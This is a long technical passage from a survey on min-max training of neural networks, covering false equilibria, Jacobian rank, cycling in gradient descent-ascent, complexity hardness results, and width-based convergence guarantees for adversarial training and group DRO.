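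Such failures need not be rare. In an earlier paper, *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) studied games whose latent payoff is linear in each player's output. They constructed maps for which a set of starting points with positive volume leads to false equilibria. They suggested that bad local optima of the individual networks could be a major source of false equilibria when two networks train against each other.

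In group DRO, the minimiser outputs the network's scores on the training images and the adversary outputs the group weights. This fits the definition exactly because the cross-entropy is convex in the scores.

Adversarial training fits this framework less well, because the perturbation passes through the same network that the minimiser is training. The two players therefore have no separate maps $F$ and $G$. The cross-entropy is also convex in the scores, whereas a maximiser needs a concave payoff. In theory, letting the adversary randomise over perturbations fixes this, because the average loss is linear in the adversary's probabilities and convex in the network's scores. But the minimiser's output then includes the scores at every allowed perturbation of every image, and a finite set of parameters cannot control infinitely many scores independently.

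### False solutions and the rank of the Jacobian

The toy's bad point illustrates a general rule. Let $u=F(\theta)$ now be a vector of outputs, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to parameter $j$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L(F(\theta),v)=J^\top\nabla_uL(u,v).$$

Suppose the left side is zero. If $J$ has full row rank, small parameter changes can move the outputs in every direction, and $J^\top$ sends only the zero vector to zero, so $\nabla_uL=0$. Since $L$ is convex in $u$, the current output then minimizes $L$ against $v$. If the adversary is also at a stationary point and either chooses $v$ directly or has a full-rank Jacobian of its own, the outputs form a saddle point of the latent game.

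A stationary point can therefore be false only where a Jacobian loses rank. At such a point, the outputs should move in some direction, but no small parameter change moves them that way. The toy example has a single output, and its Jacobian is $3\theta^2-3$, which is zero at $\theta=\pm1$. With the second parameter, the Jacobian becomes the row $(3\theta_1^2-3,\ 1)$, which is never zero.

A point where the Jacobian loses rank is not necessarily false, because the latent gradient may be zero there too. False points also don't always trap training. For example, the one-unit network with loss $(aw-1)^2$ has output $aw$ and Jacobian $(a,w)$, with the parameters in the order $w,a$. The Jacobian vanishes at $a=w=0$, which is a false point but only a saddle point, not a local minimum.

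*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) gives a test that separates these two cases. A stationary point must be a pass if parameters arbitrarily close to it compute the same function but are not stationary. For example, near $a=w=0$, the network still outputs zero at $(a,w)=(0.01,\,0)$, but the gradient there is not zero. The toy's bad point has no such neighbour, because the only other setting that gives $u=2$ is $\theta=2$, from which descent leads directly to the good solution. Training can therefore reach different solutions from two parameter settings that compute the same function.

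Training can slow down well before the rank drops. The smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ of a full-rank $J$ measures how strongly the parameters act on the output direction they influence least. If $L$ is strongly convex in $u$ with constant $\mu$, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}^2\,\|\nabla_uL\|^2\ \ge\ 2\mu\,\sigma_{\min}^2\,\big(L-\min_uL\big).$$

This is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. As long as $\sigma_{\min}$ stays away from zero, a small gradient implies a value close to the best one. In the one-parameter toy example, the squared slope of the robust loss equals $4(3\theta^2-3)^2$ times the loss itself. That factor is 36 at $\theta=0$, about 1.3 at $\theta=-0.9$ and zero at $\theta=-1$.

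Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, use the two-sided version of this condition, with one constant for each player. They name "rank collapse" as the main weakness of arguments from hidden convexity. Random initial weights may give a well-conditioned Jacobian, but it isn't guaranteed to stay that way during training. Their convergence theorem requires very wide two-layer networks to keep the parameters in a region where $\sigma_{\min}$ is bounded below.

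Training can end at points where the Jacobian loses rank, even when such points are rare. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, a 2026 paper on networks whose activation function is a power, notes that the Jacobian has its maximal possible rank at almost all parameter settings. In the toy example, the Jacobian loses rank at only two points on the line, yet training from any start below $\theta=1$ ends at one of them.

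Full row rank also requires at least as many parameters as outputs. A classifier that gives ten scores to each of 50,000 training images has 500,000 outputs. A network with fewer parameters than outputs can reach only a curved surface within the space of all outputs. Training may then stop at a point that is the best nearby on that surface but not the best overall, partly because of limits on what the network can represent.

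Trager and colleagues call a stationary point "pure" if it is also stationary on the surface of reachable functions, and "spurious" if it arises only from the parametrization. A point is pure if the rank of the Jacobian there equals the dimension of the surface. They analyze linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix per layer and have no activation function. With three inputs, three outputs and one hidden unit, such a network can compute only matrices of rank at most one. These form a five-dimensional surface in the nine-dimensional space of all $3\times3$ matrices. The surface is not convex, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two.

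For a linear network with a smooth convex loss, every local minimum that is not global is pure, meaning that it comes from the limited set of functions the network can compute and not from how the parameters represent them. If the layers are wide enough to compute every linear map, there are no non-global local minima. With a bottleneck, the squared error still has none, but other convex losses can have many. By contrast, the cubic toy model can produce every output, and its bad local minimum comes entirely from the parameterization.

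### What a wide network inherits from a narrow one

Adding units to a layer gives the network more parameters to change its outputs, but it does not remove the narrower network's stationary points. In *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that for every stationary point of a narrower network of the same depth, the loss of a fully connected network has a stationary point with the same output function. This result and the other work on widening discussed below concern ordinary training.

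The proof copies a hidden unit. Suppose a unit has input weights $w$ and output weight $a$, so that it contributes $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to a single output. Write $e_i$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on image $i$. At a stationary point,

$$\sum_i e_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad a\sum_i e_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x_i)\,x_i=0.$$

Suppose we replace the unit with two copies that have the same input weights and the output weights $\alpha a$ and $(1-\alpha)a$. The network computes the same function, so the $e_i$ do not change. The derivatives for each copy are the sums above, with the second sum multiplied by $\alpha$ or $1-\alpha$, so they are still zero. This works for any $\alpha$, so one stationary point of the narrow network becomes a line of them in the wider one.

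The copied units' extra parameters also fail to raise the Jacobian's rank at these points, because their columns are multiples of the original unit's columns. The wide network therefore behaves like the narrow one to first order.

The second-order behaviour can differ, because the copies are free to move apart. Shift their input weights to $w+s/\alpha$ and $w-s/(1-\alpha)$. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the loss changes to leading order by

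$$\frac{1}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,s^\top Ms,\qquad M=a\sum_i e_i\,\sigma''(w\cdot x_i)\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

If $M$ is negative in some direction, moving the copies apart in that direction lowers the loss for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $M$ is positive, a split with $\alpha=2$ makes the coefficient of $M$ negative, so moving the copies apart again lowers the loss. In both cases, a local minimum of the narrow network becomes a saddle point of the wider one, and this kind of escape is ruled out only when $M=0$.

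Zhang and colleagues trained a two-unit network on a small one-dimensional problem until it reached a minimum, where the loss curved upwards in every direction. After they split one unit into two, the loss had one direction of downward curvature, and after a split into three it had two. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, a stationary point that already had three such directions gained two with each added unit.

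The inherited points can also stall real training runs. A network of 500 hidden units, started from small weights on 50 data points, stalled for a while with almost the same output as the best one-unit network. Its output later ended near that of the best three-unit network. In another run, a 400-unit ReLU network stalled on 1,000 handwritten digits after its units had gathered into 58 groups, each with nearly parallel input weights. When the researchers kept one unit from each group and continued training, the smaller network stalled at the same loss and made the same predictions as the original on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images.

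By one measure, widening never makes an inherited point harder to leave. In a longer paper, *Embedding Principle* (2021), Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that the number of independent directions of downward curvature can rise but never fall when a stationary point passes into a wider network in this way. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) likewise proves that unit splitting turns a pass into another pass. Zhang, Li and colleagues also showed that a minimum can remain a minimum under every such widening only if the part of its second-derivative matrix due to the curvature of the network's outputs is exactly zero. They considered this condition stringent but left open whether any non-trivial cases meet it.

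A new unit can also help if it starts with an output weight of zero. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches*, give an example in which a one-unit network $a\,e^{w\cdot x}$ has to fit the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 at the points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. At $a=1$ and $w=(-\log3,\,0)$ it has a strict local minimum with a squared error of $2/3$. A second unit with output weight zero and input weights $(s,t)$ leaves the output unchanged. But the derivative of the loss with respect to the new output weight is

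$$\tfrac23e^{s}\big(e^{t}+e^{-t}-2\big),$$

which is positive unless $t=0$. At $s=0$ and $t=1$ it is about 0.72, so making the new weight slightly negative lowers the loss. When $t=0$ the point is stationary, but any small change in $t$ opens the way down, so it is a pass. For one-hidden-layer networks with a smooth activation, Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting*, proved a general version under mild conditions on the data. If the loss is not zero, almost every choice of input weights for the added units makes the point non-stationary, and the remaining choices give passes.

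Despite these results, wide networks can still have bad minima. A ReLU has no curvature away from its kink, so if no image in a finite training set lies exactly at a kink, $M$ is zero and splitting a unit does not create the kind of escape described above. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that bad minima can survive at any width. In its example, a ReLU network without skip connections is trained to match a fixed three-unit network with two inputs. For every width of three or more, the loss has a bad local minimum in which all output weights are positive. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds that in two-layer ReLU networks with many inputs, adding one unit destabilises the simplest bad minima, but more complex ones persist.

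Much of the splitting argument should also apply to the robust loss, although this is an inference. The split network computes the same function at every input, so each image has the same worst perturbations and the robust loss is unchanged. If each image has only one worst perturbation, the gradient calculation also holds with the attacked images in place of the $x_i$. An inherited stationary point should therefore remain stationary in robust training.

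The escape routes that extra width creates are less certain in robust training. With a smooth activation function, moving the copied neurons apart changes the outputs only to second order. If one perturbation is clearly the worst, such a small change won't make the adversary switch, so the move can still lower the robust loss. If several perturbations are tied, the adversary can pick whichever now does the most damage, and the robust loss falls only if the network improves even against that choice. Mądry and colleagues found nearly equal maxima, so there may be fewer of these routes than in ordinary training.

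### How the architecture affects the attack

In adversarial training, the adversary uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, this gradient is the transposed Jacobian of the scores with respect to the pixels, multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. If the Jacobian is close to zero, a gradient attack can stall even though a damaging perturbation lies within its limit.

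Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that gradient methods can succeed when the input Jacobian is well conditioned. They fix two networks with random weights and let the players optimise only the inputs. With a smooth activation function, suitably scaled weights and a hidden layer at least 256 times as wide as the input and the output, alternating gradient descent-ascent comes close to a saddle point with high probability. Attacks on a trained classifier are harder to analyse because training has changed the weights, the perturbation must stay within $\varepsilon$, and cross-entropy does not give the attacker the concave payoff the theorem assumes.

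The attack can fail even on a single ReLU unit. Suppose the unit outputs $\max(0,\,x-\tfrac12)$, the loss grows with this output, the image has $x=0$, and the adversary may move $x$ anywhere in $[-1,1]$. The loss is highest at $x=1$, but the gradient at $x=0$ is zero, so an attack that starts at the image never moves. A uniformly random start lands where the gradient is nonzero only one time in four. With the smooth activation $\log(1+e^{x-1/2})$, the gradient at the image is about 0.38, which moves the attack toward $x=1$.

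When the attack on the ReLU unit stalls, the training update leaves the weakness in place, because the unit is inactive at $x=0$ and the gradient with respect to its weights is also zero. An evaluator who uses the same attack will miss the weakness too, which is a case of gradient masking.

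## Does gradient training settle on a solution at all?

In the toy game with the cubic output, training settled at a bad point. It settled because the adversary gave its exact best reply at every step. When both players take small gradient steps instead, training may never settle.

### Three ways to play $xy$

Take $f(x,y)=xy$, where both players may choose any number. The origin is the only stationary point and also the saddle point. In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (GDA), both players compute their gradients at the current point and then move:

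$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x.$$

The joint step $(-\eta y,\eta x)$ is at right angles to $(x,y)$, so by Pythagoras each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by about 64% every 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the origin at a constant distance.

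In alternating GDA, the maximiser updates using the minimiser's new position, so $y'=y+\eta x'$. Substitution shows that $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ then stays constant. For $\eta<2$ its level curves are ellipses, and the players move around one of them, neither converging to the origin nor diverging.

In the extragradient method, the players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, then return to where they were and take the real step with those gradients. Each real step multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is less than one for $\eta<1$, so the players spiral in. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance shrinks by about 39% every 100 steps.

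### Recurrence in hidden bilinear games

Putting networks between the players and this kind of payoff does not remove the circling. In their 2019 paper, Flokas and colleagues studied payoffs of the form $F(\theta)^\top U\,G(\phi)$, where $U$ is a fixed matrix. In the smallest case each player has two moves, and its network outputs the probability of the first one, $f(\theta)$ or $g(\phi)$. Suppose the latent game has a single mixed equilibrium at $f=p$, $g=q$. GDA with infinitely small steps then follows

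$$\dot\theta=-v\,(g-q)\,\nabla f(\theta),\qquad \dot\phi=v\,(f-p)\,\nabla g(\phi),$$

where $v$ is a non-zero number computed from $U$.

The opponent affects only the speed and the sign of each player's motion. Each network therefore slides back and forth along one gradient curve of its own output, and since $f$ always increases in one direction along that curve, the value of $f$ determines $\theta$. This makes it possible to write down the quantity

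$$H=\int_p^f\frac{z-p}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\,dz+\int_q^g\frac{z-q}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,dz,$$

with each gradient taken at the point of the curve where the output equals $z$. Its rate of change is $-v(f-p)(g-q)+v(g-q)(f-p)=0$. $H$ is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so a run that starts elsewhere can never arrive. Flokas and colleagues prove that every run from a safe start is periodic.

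In matching pennies, for example, $p=q=\tfrac12$. If each network is a single sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the integrals give

$$H=\frac12\left(\frac1{f(1-f)}+\frac1{g(1-g)}\right)-4.$$

A run that starts at $f=0.9$, $g=0.5$ swings to $f=0.1$ and back without end. Flokas and colleagues show that the time averages of $f$ and $g$ nevertheless converge to $p$ and $q$, and the average payoff converges to the value of the game. A player who saved many parameter settings along the orbit and drew one at random would approximate the mixed equilibrium, although settings near the end of the run are no better than those near the start.

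With more than two moves, the orbits may not close. If each output is a sigmoid with its own parameters, almost every run repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, which is called Poincaré recurrence. Simultaneous steps of finite size are worse for convergence, because $H$ can then never decrease.

Unsafe starts can lead to the false equilibria mentioned earlier. For example, in these equations, suppose that $v$ is positive, $p=0.5$, and $\theta$ starts on the slope leading up to a local maximum of $f$, whose value is 0.3. Since $f$ stays below $p$, the maximiser keeps lowering $g$ until it reaches a local minimum of its own network. If $g$ is below $q$ there, the minimiser keeps raising $f$ until it reaches 0.3. Both players then stop, although neither output has the value the equilibrium requires, and the same happens from all nearby starts. Flokas and colleagues prove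 that this also happens with finite steps for suitable networks and step sizes.

### Cycles that attract

The circles of $xy$ are fragile, and a slight change to the payoff can destroy them. It can also leave a single cycle that draws in the runs around it. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, give the example

$$f(x,y)=xy+\epsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right)$$

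with a small positive $\epsilon$. With infinitely small steps, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $\epsilon y^2(1-y^2)$. Around a circle of radius $r$, the average of $y^2$ is $r^2/2$ and the average of $y^4$ is $3r^4/8$, so growth and shrinkage balance when $r^2=4/3$. Runs inside this circle drift outwards and runs outside it drift inwards. The only stationary point is the origin, so the cycle that attracts them contains none.

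Hsieh and colleagues prove that changing the method does not rule out such cycles if the step sizes shrink towards zero at the usual rates. A run that starts close enough to a cycle, with small enough steps, converges to it with probability as close to one as desired. The result covers simultaneous and alternating GDA, extragradient, and versions in which each player takes a fixed number of steps per turn, all with noisy gradients.

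This result depends on the steps shrinking. Extragradient pulls inwards by an amount of order $\eta^2$, while the extra term in $f$ pushes outwards by an amount of order $\eta\epsilon$, so the outward push is larger once $\eta$ is small. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and a fixed step of 0.1, the inward pull is larger and the run spirals in to the origin. The origin is still not a solution, because the payoff curves upwards in $y$ there and the maximiser would gain by moving away. The game has no local minimax point anywhere.

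Their second example has a stable stationary point near $(0.08,\,0.41)$, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels runs that come near the cycle. Hsieh and colleagues describe the point as a desirable solution, but it isn't one under this report's definitions, because the second derivative in $y$ is about $+0.37$ there, which puts the maximiser at a local minimum. They say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

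Group DRO can cycle too, because its group weights carry over from one step to the next. One example is the two-group game $x^4/4-x^2/2+xy$, which has no saddle point. If $x$ descends and $y$ ascends the gradient at equal speed, with $y$ kept between $-1$ and $1$, the origin is the only fixed point, and any small displacement from it grows. The group weight and $x$ then oscillate indefinitely, although $x=0$ minimizes the worst-group loss.

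### The hardness of finding a stationary point

A cleverer algorithm might avoid these cycles. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that, in the worst case, none is likely to do so efficiently. Their target is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-local min-max point, where neither player can improve its payoff by $\varepsilon$ or more with a move of length at most $\delta$. They assume that the payoff changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance and its gradient by at most $L$. How hard the search is depends on $\delta$:

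- If $\delta<\varepsilon/G$, every point qualifies.
- If $\delta<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, such points always exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete.
- If $\delta$ is comparable to the size of the whole domain, there may be no such point, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a parity argument guarantees a solution but no one knows an efficient general way to find it. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium. The hardness in the middle case holds even if $L$, $G$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ grow only polynomially with the number of variables $d$. It also applies to finding approximate fixed points of GDA, where the players would stop moving.

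Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. An algorithm that uses only values and gradients of the payoff may need exponentially many queries in $d$. To minimise an ordinary function with values between $-B$ and $B$, gradient descent needs on the order of $BL/\varepsilon$ queries, because each step lowers the loss, which cannot fall below $-B$. In GDA, one player's progress can undo the other's.

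The 2020 theorem does not cover robust training, because its proof uses coupled constraints, in which one player's allowed choices depend on what the other has chosen. In robust training, the attacker's pixel limit does not depend on the network's parameters. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the argument and extended it to bilinear payoffs, but kept the coupling. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) removed it, proving PPAD-hardness when each player chooses from its own cube $[0,1]^d$. They built a game in which any approximate solution also solves one of two problems already known to be hard.

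These are worst-case results about specially built payoffs, so they do not show whether training a network on images is a hard instance. They also do not apply to group DRO with a smooth network, because the payoff there is concave in the group weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni cite many algorithms that converge at polynomial rates in that case.

Other kinds of structure help as well. Write $F(u)$ for the vector $(\nabla_xf,\,-\nabla_yf)$ at $u=(x,y)$. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, assume a stationary point $u^*$ such that

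$$\langle F(u),\,u-u^*\rangle\ \ge\ -\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|F(u)\|^2\quad\text{for every }u,$$

with $0\le\rho<1/(4L)$. When $\rho=0$, a GDA step never points away from $u^*$, and a positive $\rho$ allows it to do so slightly. Under this condition a version of extragradient with a longer trial step finds a point with gradient norm $\varepsilon$ in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The game $xy$ satisfies the inequality with $\rho=0$, and the first example of Hsieh and colleagues satisfies it with $\rho=2\epsilon$, which fits the finding that a large enough fixed step escapes the cycle.

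Neural networks will usually violate the condition, because reordering their hidden units produces many copies of every stationary point. If a game has a second stationary point, and the Jacobian of $F$ is invertible there, then at some nearby points $F$ points the wrong way by more than the right-hand side allows.

### Moving the maximiser faster

A practitioner can also change the relative speed of the players by making the maximiser's step size $\gamma$ times the minimiser's. For small steps, this is nearly the same as taking $\gamma$ ascent steps for every descent step. Jin and colleagues asked which stationary points are stable under this method, meaning that runs started nearby converge to them.

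Consider $f(x,y)=-cx^2+bxy-y^2$ with $c>0$ and $b^2>4c$, which has a local minimax point at the origin. With infinitely small steps, the matrix that governs motion near the origin is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2c/\gamma & -b/\gamma\\ b & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant, $(b^2-4c)/\gamma$, is positive, so the origin is stable exactly when the trace, $2c/\gamma-2$, is negative, which means $\gamma>c$. The earlier example $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ has $c=1$, so GDA converges to the solution only if the maximiser is the faster player. No fixed $\gamma$ works for every game, because some games have a larger $c$.

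Jin and colleagues prove that, as $\gamma$ tends to infinity, the stable points of GDA are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from possible extra points where the matrix $f_{yy}$ is singular. In the second example of Hsieh and colleagues, the stable point, which is not a local minimax point, becomes unstable once $\gamma$ exceeds about 1.24. The exception covers $xy$, where $f_{yy}=0$ and a faster maximiser only stretches the circles into ellipses. The theorem identifies where GDA can settle but does not guarantee that it will.

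The guarantee is stronger if the maximiser finishes its search before each descent step. For the payoff $xy$ with $y$ between $-1$ and $1$, the maximiser picks $1$ or $-1$ to match the sign of $x$, so the worst-case payoff is $|x|$. Descent then moves $x$ straight towards zero and keeps it within one step of zero. The earlier guarantee of Jin and colleagues for descent on the robust loss applies to this setting. It holds for an iterate picked at random from the run, not necessarily for the last one.

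### When the attack restarts at every step

Adversarial training resembles this last method more than it resembles GDA. Each PGD attack starts fresh, so only the network's parameters carry over from one step to the next. The cycles above depend on the maximiser's position carrying over too. For the objective $xy$, suppose the maximiser always restarts at $y=0$ and takes one ascent step of size $s$. This gives $y=sx$, and the minimiser then moves to $(1-\eta s)x$, so the iterates no longer circle.

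Training with PGD still works on the surrogate loss, not the robust loss. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, replace the maximum by the output of the attack. If $\mathcal A(\theta,z)$ is the perturbation that the attack finds for parameters $\theta$ and random choices $z$, the objective becomes

$$g(\theta)=\mathbb E_z\big[f(\theta,\mathcal A(\theta,z))\big].$$

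The function $g$ depends only on the parameters $\theta$, so minimising it is an ordinary non-convex problem. If $f$ is smooth and the attack's output varies smoothly with $\theta$, stochastic gradient descent on $g$ reaches an $\varepsilon$-stationary point in $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ steps. It also lowers a smoothed version of $g$ almost steadily on average, which rules out cycles.

The result is consistent with the hardness theorems because finding a stationary point of $g$ is an easier problem. At such a point, there may still be a better perturbation nearby that the adversary's algorithm misses. For instance, an attack that stalls on an inactive ReLU unit leaves $g$ low even though the robust loss is high.

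Standard adversarial training does not exactly descend $g$ either. The full gradient is

$$\nabla g=\mathbb E_z\big[\nabla_\theta f+D\mathcal A\,\nabla_\delta f\big],$$

where $D\mathcal A$ describes how the attack's output shifts with the parameters. Standard training drops the second term, the shortcut that Danskin's theorem justifies for an exact attack. With a weak attack the remaining term can point the wrong way. In $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, let the attack start at $y=0$ and take one ascent step of size 0.05, so that $y=0.25x$. Then $g(x)=0.1875x^2$, which is smallest at $x=0$ and has slope $0.375x$. The slope with $y$ held fixed is $-2x+5y=-0.75x$, so the minimiser moves away from zero. With a step of 0.5 the attack finds the exact best reply, $y=2.5x$, and both slopes equal $10.5x$. With many parameters, the truncated gradients need not be the gradient of any function at all, and the guarantee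 against cycles then lapses.

Fiez and colleagues compared the two gradients by training a convolutional network on MNIST handwritten digits against an adversary that took ten steps of gradient ascent. Over five runs, the full gradient gave better accuracy under attack than the truncated one, and both did much better than training without an adversary. On a one-parameter generative adversarial network where simultaneous and alternating GDA both cycle, restarting the maximiser alone made training converge with either gradient, though more slowly with the truncated one.

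The theory only partly covers practical attacks. For a general payoff, the bound on how sharply the attack's output can vary with $\theta$ is $(1+\eta L)^T$ after $T$ steps of size $\eta$. With $\eta L=1$ and ten steps, the bound is 1,024, and the number of training steps in the guarantee grows with the bound. Fiez and colleagues consider exponential growth unavoidable in the worst case, but did not see it in the gradients they measured on MNIST. PGD falls outside the theory because its projection onto the perturbation limit is not smooth, so Fiez and colleagues ran their attacks without projection. The sign function in PGD and the kinks of ReLU units also break the smoothness assumptions.

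## Does a wide enough network always reach a good solution?

A wide network can still have bad local minima, but training that starts from random weights may never come near them. Most proofs that wide networks train well rely on the random start keeping training away from these minima. The strongest such proof for min-max problems covers games between two wide networks, and adversarial training does not meet its conditions. For adversarial training, researchers have proved only that a wide enough network reaches a low loss against the attack used in training.

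### How width protects the Jacobian

In the toy game with the cubic output, training from zero got stuck at $u=2$ instead of reaching $u=3$. Now combine $m$ of these cubic units:

$$u=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\theta_j^3-3\theta_j\big).$$

If all the parameters start at zero, they have equal gradients and move together. When they reach $-t$, the output is $u=\sqrt m\,(3t-t^3)$, which rises to a peak of $2\sqrt m$ at $t=1$. With one or two units, this peak is below 3, so training still gets stuck. With three units, training reaches $u=3$ at $t\approx0.68$, and with 100 units at $t\approx0.10$.

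The length of the Jacobian is $3-3t^2$. It falls from 3 to 1.60 with three units, but only to 2.97 with 100. The 100 parameters together move a distance of about 1, and the nearest point where the Jacobian vanishes is 10 away. With many units, each has to change only a little, so the output stays almost linear in the parameters throughout training.

For a network with many outputs, the matrix to watch is $JJ^\top$, the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two images measures how much a gradient step on one image's output moves the output on the other. Its smallest eigenvalue is $\sigma_{\min}^2$, the square of the Jacobian's smallest singular value. As the width tends to infinity, the kernel hardly changes during training. For a network with one hidden layer, Gao and colleagues write the limiting kernel as

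$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E_w\big[\langle x\,\sigma'(w\cdot x),\;x'\,\sigma'(w\cdot x')\rangle\big],$$

where $w$ is a random Gaussian vector. For ReLU units and images scaled to length one, this equals $\cos\psi\,(\pi-\psi)/(2\pi)$, where $\psi$ is the angle between the two images.

The kernel equals $1/2$ for an image paired with itself and $1/6$ for two images 60 degrees apart, so the smallest eigenvalue of the two images' $2\times2$ kernel matrix is $1/3$. If the images are only 0.1 radians apart, it drops to about 0.018, because the network can hardly change one output without changing the other. This is a problem for adversarial training, whose loss involves many slightly different versions of each image. Gao and colleagues note that the Jacobian for the robust loss need not have full rank.

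### From random weights to a saddle point

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis study games in which each player trains a network with one hidden layer. Write $u$ for the outputs of the minimiser's network on its training inputs and $v$ for those of the maximiser's network. The latent payoff has the form

$$L(u,v)=I_1(u)+u^\top Av-I_3(v),$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix, and $I_1$ and $I_3$ are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as sharply as some parabola. The payoff of the toy game has this form, with $I_1(u)=\tfrac12(u-3)^2$ and $I_3(v)=\tfrac12v^2+3v$.

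The proof begins with the random starting weights. If these are Gaussian and the training inputs are varied enough, the smallest singular value of each network's Jacobian is, with high probability, at least of order $\sqrt m$ for hidden width $m$. Strong convexity of the latent game then gives a two-sided PL condition. With $f(\theta,\phi)$ for the payoff as a function of the parameters, it reads

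$$\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2\ge2\mu_1\big(f-\min_{\theta'}f(\theta',\phi)\big),\qquad \|\nabla_\phi f\|^2\ge2\mu_2\big(\max_{\phi'}f(\theta,\phi')-f\big).$$

Each constant is the player's strong convexity constant in the latent game multiplied by $\sigma_{\min}^2$ of that player's Jacobian. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are positive and both gradients are zero, the first inequality implies that the minimiser cannot improve, and the second implies the same for the maximiser. Every stationary point is then a saddle point.

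The Jacobian has full rank at the start, but training could move the weights to a point where it loses rank. Suppose its smallest singular value is $s$ at the start, and the Jacobian changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance in parameter space. Within a distance of $s/(2\beta)$ from the starting weights, the smallest singular value stays above $s/2$. For these networks, $\beta$ does not grow with the width $m$ provided the output weights stay bounded, so this distance grows like $\sqrt m$.

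The next step bounds how far training can travel. It uses a 2020 theorem of Yang, Kiyavash and He on alternating GDA under the two-sided PL condition. They track the quantity

$$P_t=\Big(\max_\phi f(\theta_t,\phi)-f^*\Big)+\lambda\Big(\max_\phi f(\theta_t,\phi)-f(\theta_t,\phi_t)\Big),$$

where $f^*$ is the value at the saddle point and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The first bracket measures how far the minimiser's worst-case payoff is from the best possible, and the second measures how much the maximiser could still gain. $P_t$ shrinks by at least a constant factor $c<1$ at every step. The distance moved at step $t$ is at most a constant times $c^{t/2}\sqrt{P_0}$, and the sum of these distances is a geometric series. The whole path therefore has a length of at most a constant times $\sqrt{P_0}/(1-\sqrt c)$.

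If this length is less than the radius of the safe region, training cannot leave it, so the PL condition holds at every step and the players converge to a saddle point exponentially fast. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis choose the width to make $P_0$ small enough relative to the region. They observe that a small $P_0$ also means the random starting point is already fairly close to equilibrium. Their theorem does not describe training that crosses a rough landscape to reach a good solution far from where it started.

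Exponential convergence can still be slow. Under the theorem of Yang and colleagues,

$$c=1-\frac{\mu_1\mu_2^2}{36\,\ell^3},$$

where $\ell$ bounds how fast the gradient of $f$ can change. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are both a tenth of $\ell$, the bound on $P_t$ halves about every 25,000 steps. The theorem also sets the maximiser's step size at $1/\ell$ and the minimiser's at $\mu_2^2/(18\ell^3)$, so in this example the maximiser's step is 1,800 times larger. A faster maximiser also helped in the local stability results of Jin and colleagues.

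Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's only simulation used two fixed random networks, so it did not test the theorem on trained networks. Two players, each controlling the five inputs to one network, played a regularised version of rock-paper-scissors. With a step size of 0.01 and at most 100,000 steps, both players' strategies converged to equal probabilities for the three moves.

### How wide is wide enough?

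For $n$ training inputs of dimension $d$ and a strong convexity constant $\mu$, the theorem asks for a hidden width of order

$$\mu^2\,\frac{n^3}{d}$$

up to logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images and $d=3{,}072$ pixel values per image. With $\mu=1$ and the unknown constants ignored, the width comes to about $4\times10^{10}$ hidden units. With ten output scores, such a network would have about $1.25\times10^{14}$ weights. By contrast, a network with one hidden layer needs only 163 units to have as many weights as the 500,000 training scores, which is the minimum for a Jacobian of full row rank.

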